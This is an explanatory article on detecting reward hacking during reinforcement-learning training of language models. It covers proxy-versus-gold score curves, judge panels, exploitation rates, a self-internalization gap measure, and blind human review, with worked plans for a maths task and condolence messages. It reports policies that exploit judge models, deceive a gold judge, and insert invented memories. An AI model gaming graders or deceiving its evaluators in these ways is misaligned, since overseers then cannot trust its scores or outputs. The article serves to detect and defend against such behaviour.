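Condolence messages have no agreed right answers, so a developer needs several people to judge each pair of drafts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one draft scores 0.85 higher than the other, 70% of people should prefer it. The developer can collect all the pairs with about that gap and count how often people prefer the higher-scoring draft. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the reward model is overconfident, even if it usually picks the more popular draft. Gehrmann notes that reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report accuracy without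 checking this calibration.

Even a well-calibrated reward model may fail to distinguish which draft suits which reader. To test for this, the developer has to include facts about the reader in the prompt, vary those facts, and check whether the preferred draft changes too.

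## How can one tell that a score has come apart from judgement during training?

A test before training shows only how a grader handles the answers in that test, and training changes the answers the model gives. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A grader might likewise miss a larger share of wrong answers as a policy improves during training, although the study didn't train a policy.

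A judge model that is more accurate before training can still be exploited more often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies on maths problems against several judge models. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy also showed markedly different patterns of reward hacking when the researchers changed the prompts and their order, the number of answers per prompt, or the learning rate. Developers therefore have to keep checking for exploitation during training.

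### Scoring every answer twice

The usual check is to score the policy's answers with both the training reward and a better judgement that training never uses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked two such scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they called overoptimisation.

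They optimised in two ways: by picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, known as best-of-n, and by training with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

With d for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

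- Best-of-n: gold = d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further gains shrink as d grows. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4, n is about 147, and the gold score has risen by 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 standard deviations. Picking the best of 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.45, although the winning answer has a higher proxy score.

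The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL of about 55. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a safe KL limit for one method is no guide to the other.

The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

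Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score still rises, but by half as much as the proxy score. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers change. For example, a reward model that learned from moderately warm condolence messages to prefer warmth makes such errors once the messages become effusive.

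### What later experiments changed

The same curve fits DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length during training did not remove the decline in the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data lets a developer optimize. In their model, the best possible gain grows with the square root of the smaller of KL and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the data therefore supports about ln 2, or 0.69, more KL. In best-of-n, where KL is roughly ln n − 1, this increase corresponds to doubling n.

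More comparisons raise the peak gold score slowly. The predicted curve follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from 3.21 to 3.55 between 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, using simulated preferences and without training a policy. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve based on the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

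More troublingly, policies can learn to fool the gold judge too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with current judge models and GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar rise and fall, while those trained against judges that reasoned first earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read the outputs of this second group, they saw that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. The same outputs did well on a public benchmark with a different judge. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might fail once policies could manipulate a grader, and one of the policies that did so here was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

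### When two curves part

In their rubric dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps. In an ordinary run on medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

Yang and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the training judge's and stronger judge's scores move in opposite directions, and they ignore the size of the gap. A training judge that is always 29 points too generous produces a large gap from the start, but constant generosity can't make one score fall while the other rises. Divergence can still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change with the policy, for example if it marks long answers too harshly and the answers are getting longer. They therefore also looked at which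 criteria the training judge was crediting wrongly.

The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so it was used only for periodic checks. But checks can't be too rare. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong. Its researchers planted eight known biases in judges, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. An AI agent that audited the runs without access to the judge flagged all six.

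### A panel of judges and the exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three stronger models, each from a different company, to check the training verifier's marks at successive checkpoints. All three models mark the same answers as the verifier on the same rubric, so any gap between their scores and the verifier's comes from the marking, not the rubric.

A total score mixes new errors with ones that were there from the start. The researchers therefore look only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training verifier marks as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. Using the rubric's weights, they calculate

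exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 50 and the whole panel rejects credits worth 20, the rate is 40%. On 300 test prompts in each field, the rates were:

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

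In medicine, policies two and four times as large showed a similar rise of about 25 points under the weak verifier. HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, were consistent with this. The policy's score peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong verifier it kept its gains to the end.

The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't making more use of the verifier's errors. Suppose one interval brings 60 deserved new credits and 40 undeserved ones, and a later interval brings 20 and 40. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because the policy is making fewer real improvements. Developers should also look at the number of undeserved credits. In these runs that number did grow, and the panel's score levelled off while the training reward kept rising. Even when the number stays flat, a policy whose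 new credits are mostly undeserved has little left to gain from that verifier.

### A check that needs no second judge

Panel marks are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They first put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

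gap = average ln(probability without the rubric) − average ln(probability with the rubric)

If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.54, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91–0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of each run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The gap could also have closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse, but under the weak medical verifier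 the panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

A developer could stop training when the gap stops closing and keep the checkpoint where it was smallest. In the medical runs with a weak verifier, the panel scored the checkpoint chosen this way at most 0.13% below the best one, and the checkpoint with the highest training reward 0.45–1.81% below it, so the benefit is small on that measure. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and the method needs a written rubric, so it can't be used with an ordinary reward model. It also can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong medical verifier, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric rated the run's final answers below the original model's.

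### How good is the reference?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared each panel member with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks in each field. They report macro-F1, which averages a score for the passes and a score for the fails so that the commoner mark doesn't dominate. Each score is

F1 = 2 × agreed marks ÷ (judge's marks of that kind + expert's marks of that kind)

Suppose an expert passes 60 criteria and fails 40, and the judge agrees on 50 of the passes and 31 of the fails. The judge has then given 59 passes and 41 fails, so F1 is 100 ÷ 119 = 0.84 for passes and 62 ÷ 81 = 0.77 for fails, and macro-F1 is about 80%.

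The panel members scored between 79.4% and 81.3%, which the researchers say is within the range of agreement between human experts. But the strong training verifier scored 80.2% in medicine and 80.1% in science, so the panel provided a second opinion that wasn't shown to be better than the verifier's. Unanimous rejections did no better than individual members, at 80.5% and 80.3%. The answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel marks the unusual answers a policy gives late in training.

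Unanimity would be more convincing if the judges made independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the commonest answer among 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

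The correlation between the judges was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

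Using models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between judges. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Panels of ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. Kohli tested only classification and choices between two answers, so the figure for rubric marks may differ. Even so, Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds, which is true only if the panel's unanimous rejections are nearly always right.

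### When people have to read the answers

People need to read the answers when the reference may share the training grader's weaknesses. This is usually the case for tone and writing, where no program can settle a dispute between judges. In the SOTOPIA-RL experiments, for example, people gave little credit for the final gain in GPT-4o's scores. People should also read a sample when two model judges disagree, the style of the answers changes noticeably, or scores rise surprisingly fast. Liu and colleagues' policies would have passed a check only for a falling gold score.

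The review should be blind, because readers who expect progress may otherwise see it where there is none. Readers see one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier checkpoint, in random order, and don't know which is which or how either scored.

Readers are also inconsistent, as METR's maintainers were. To measure this noise, the developer can give some pairs to two readers. If each pair has a better answer and the readers err independently, agreement on 68% of pairs means that each finds the better answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the newer answer is really better in 60% of pairs, readers will choose it in

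0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of them. If readers stick to their own choices when they see the same pair again weeks later but still disagree with each other, the cause is probably taste, and this correction doesn't apply.

For an 80% chance of detecting a preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a review needs about 2 ÷ δ² comparisons, where δ is the distance from an even split:

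| Readers choose the newer answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 56% | 556 |
| 52% | 5,000 |

In the example above, noise in the readers' judgements raises the number of comparisons needed from 200 to 556. Each comparison should use a different prompt, because ten people's readings of the same 20 pairs give much less information than single readings of 200 different pairs. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one, which is a good reason to require the same warning twice in a row.

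Detecting rare faults requires counting them rather than asking which outputs people prefer. If 2% of condolence messages contain an invented memory, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such message.

### A plan for a maths task

Suppose a judge model supplies the reward because the answers come in many forms. The developer sets aside 500 new problems with whole-number answers, which a strict program can check, and never uses that program's verdicts in training. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers all 500 problems, and the developer measures the share of answers that the judge accepts but the program rejects. Under Lyu and colleagues' rule, which the developer adopts, an alarm goes off if this share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive checks.

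| Step | Judge accepts | Program finds right | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | 55% | 54% | 3% |
| 120 | 60% | 54% | 8% |
| 140 | 66% | 53% | 15% |

In this invented run, the alarm goes off at step 140. The share of right answers has hardly changed by then, and its standard error with 500 answers is about 2 points, so the developer could not yet have detected the problem from accuracy alone. The developer should also calculate the last column separately for hard problems, since Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems.

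The developer now pauses training and has people read 100 of the disputed answers without seeing either verdict, because strict programs reject some right answers. When Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand, their program was wrong about five, all correct answers that the policy had failed to put in a box. If most of the disputed answers are wrong, the developer should stop the run, go back to step 100 and repair the judge. If most are right, the developer should repair the hidden program instead and can continue training.

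### A plan for condolence messages

Here a reward model supplies the score, and there is no program to check it. The developer sets aside 600 requests, each with some facts about the bereaved colleague. Every 25 steps, three judge models compare new messages for 200 of these requests with messages from the last checkpoint that people approved. If the reward rises while the judges' preference for the newer messages falls at two consecutive checks, training pauses for a human review. Every 100 steps, even if nothing looks wrong, people compare all 600 pairs of messages blind, and a second reader also compares 100 of them.

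Suppose that by step 200 the average reward has risen from 5.8 to 7.1 and the judges prefer the newer messages in 64% of pairs, but human readers prefer them in only 282 of 600 pairs (47%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 51%). Correcting for readers who pick the better message only 80% of the time raises the upper end of that interval to about 52%. The developer should stop training and return to the approved checkpoint, because the reward model and the judges share a bias that the readers don't.

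If people had chosen the newer messages in 336 pairs, or 56%, the interval would have run from 52% to 60%. Training could then continue, with step 200 as the new approved checkpoint. A result of 52% would be inconclusive, and it is sensible to decide in advance to stop after two such results in a row.

The readers also check 150 of the newer messages against the users' requests and count invented memories. If the count has gone from none to eight, training should stop even if people prefer the newer messages, because an invented memory can make a message more moving to a reader who doesn't know it is false.
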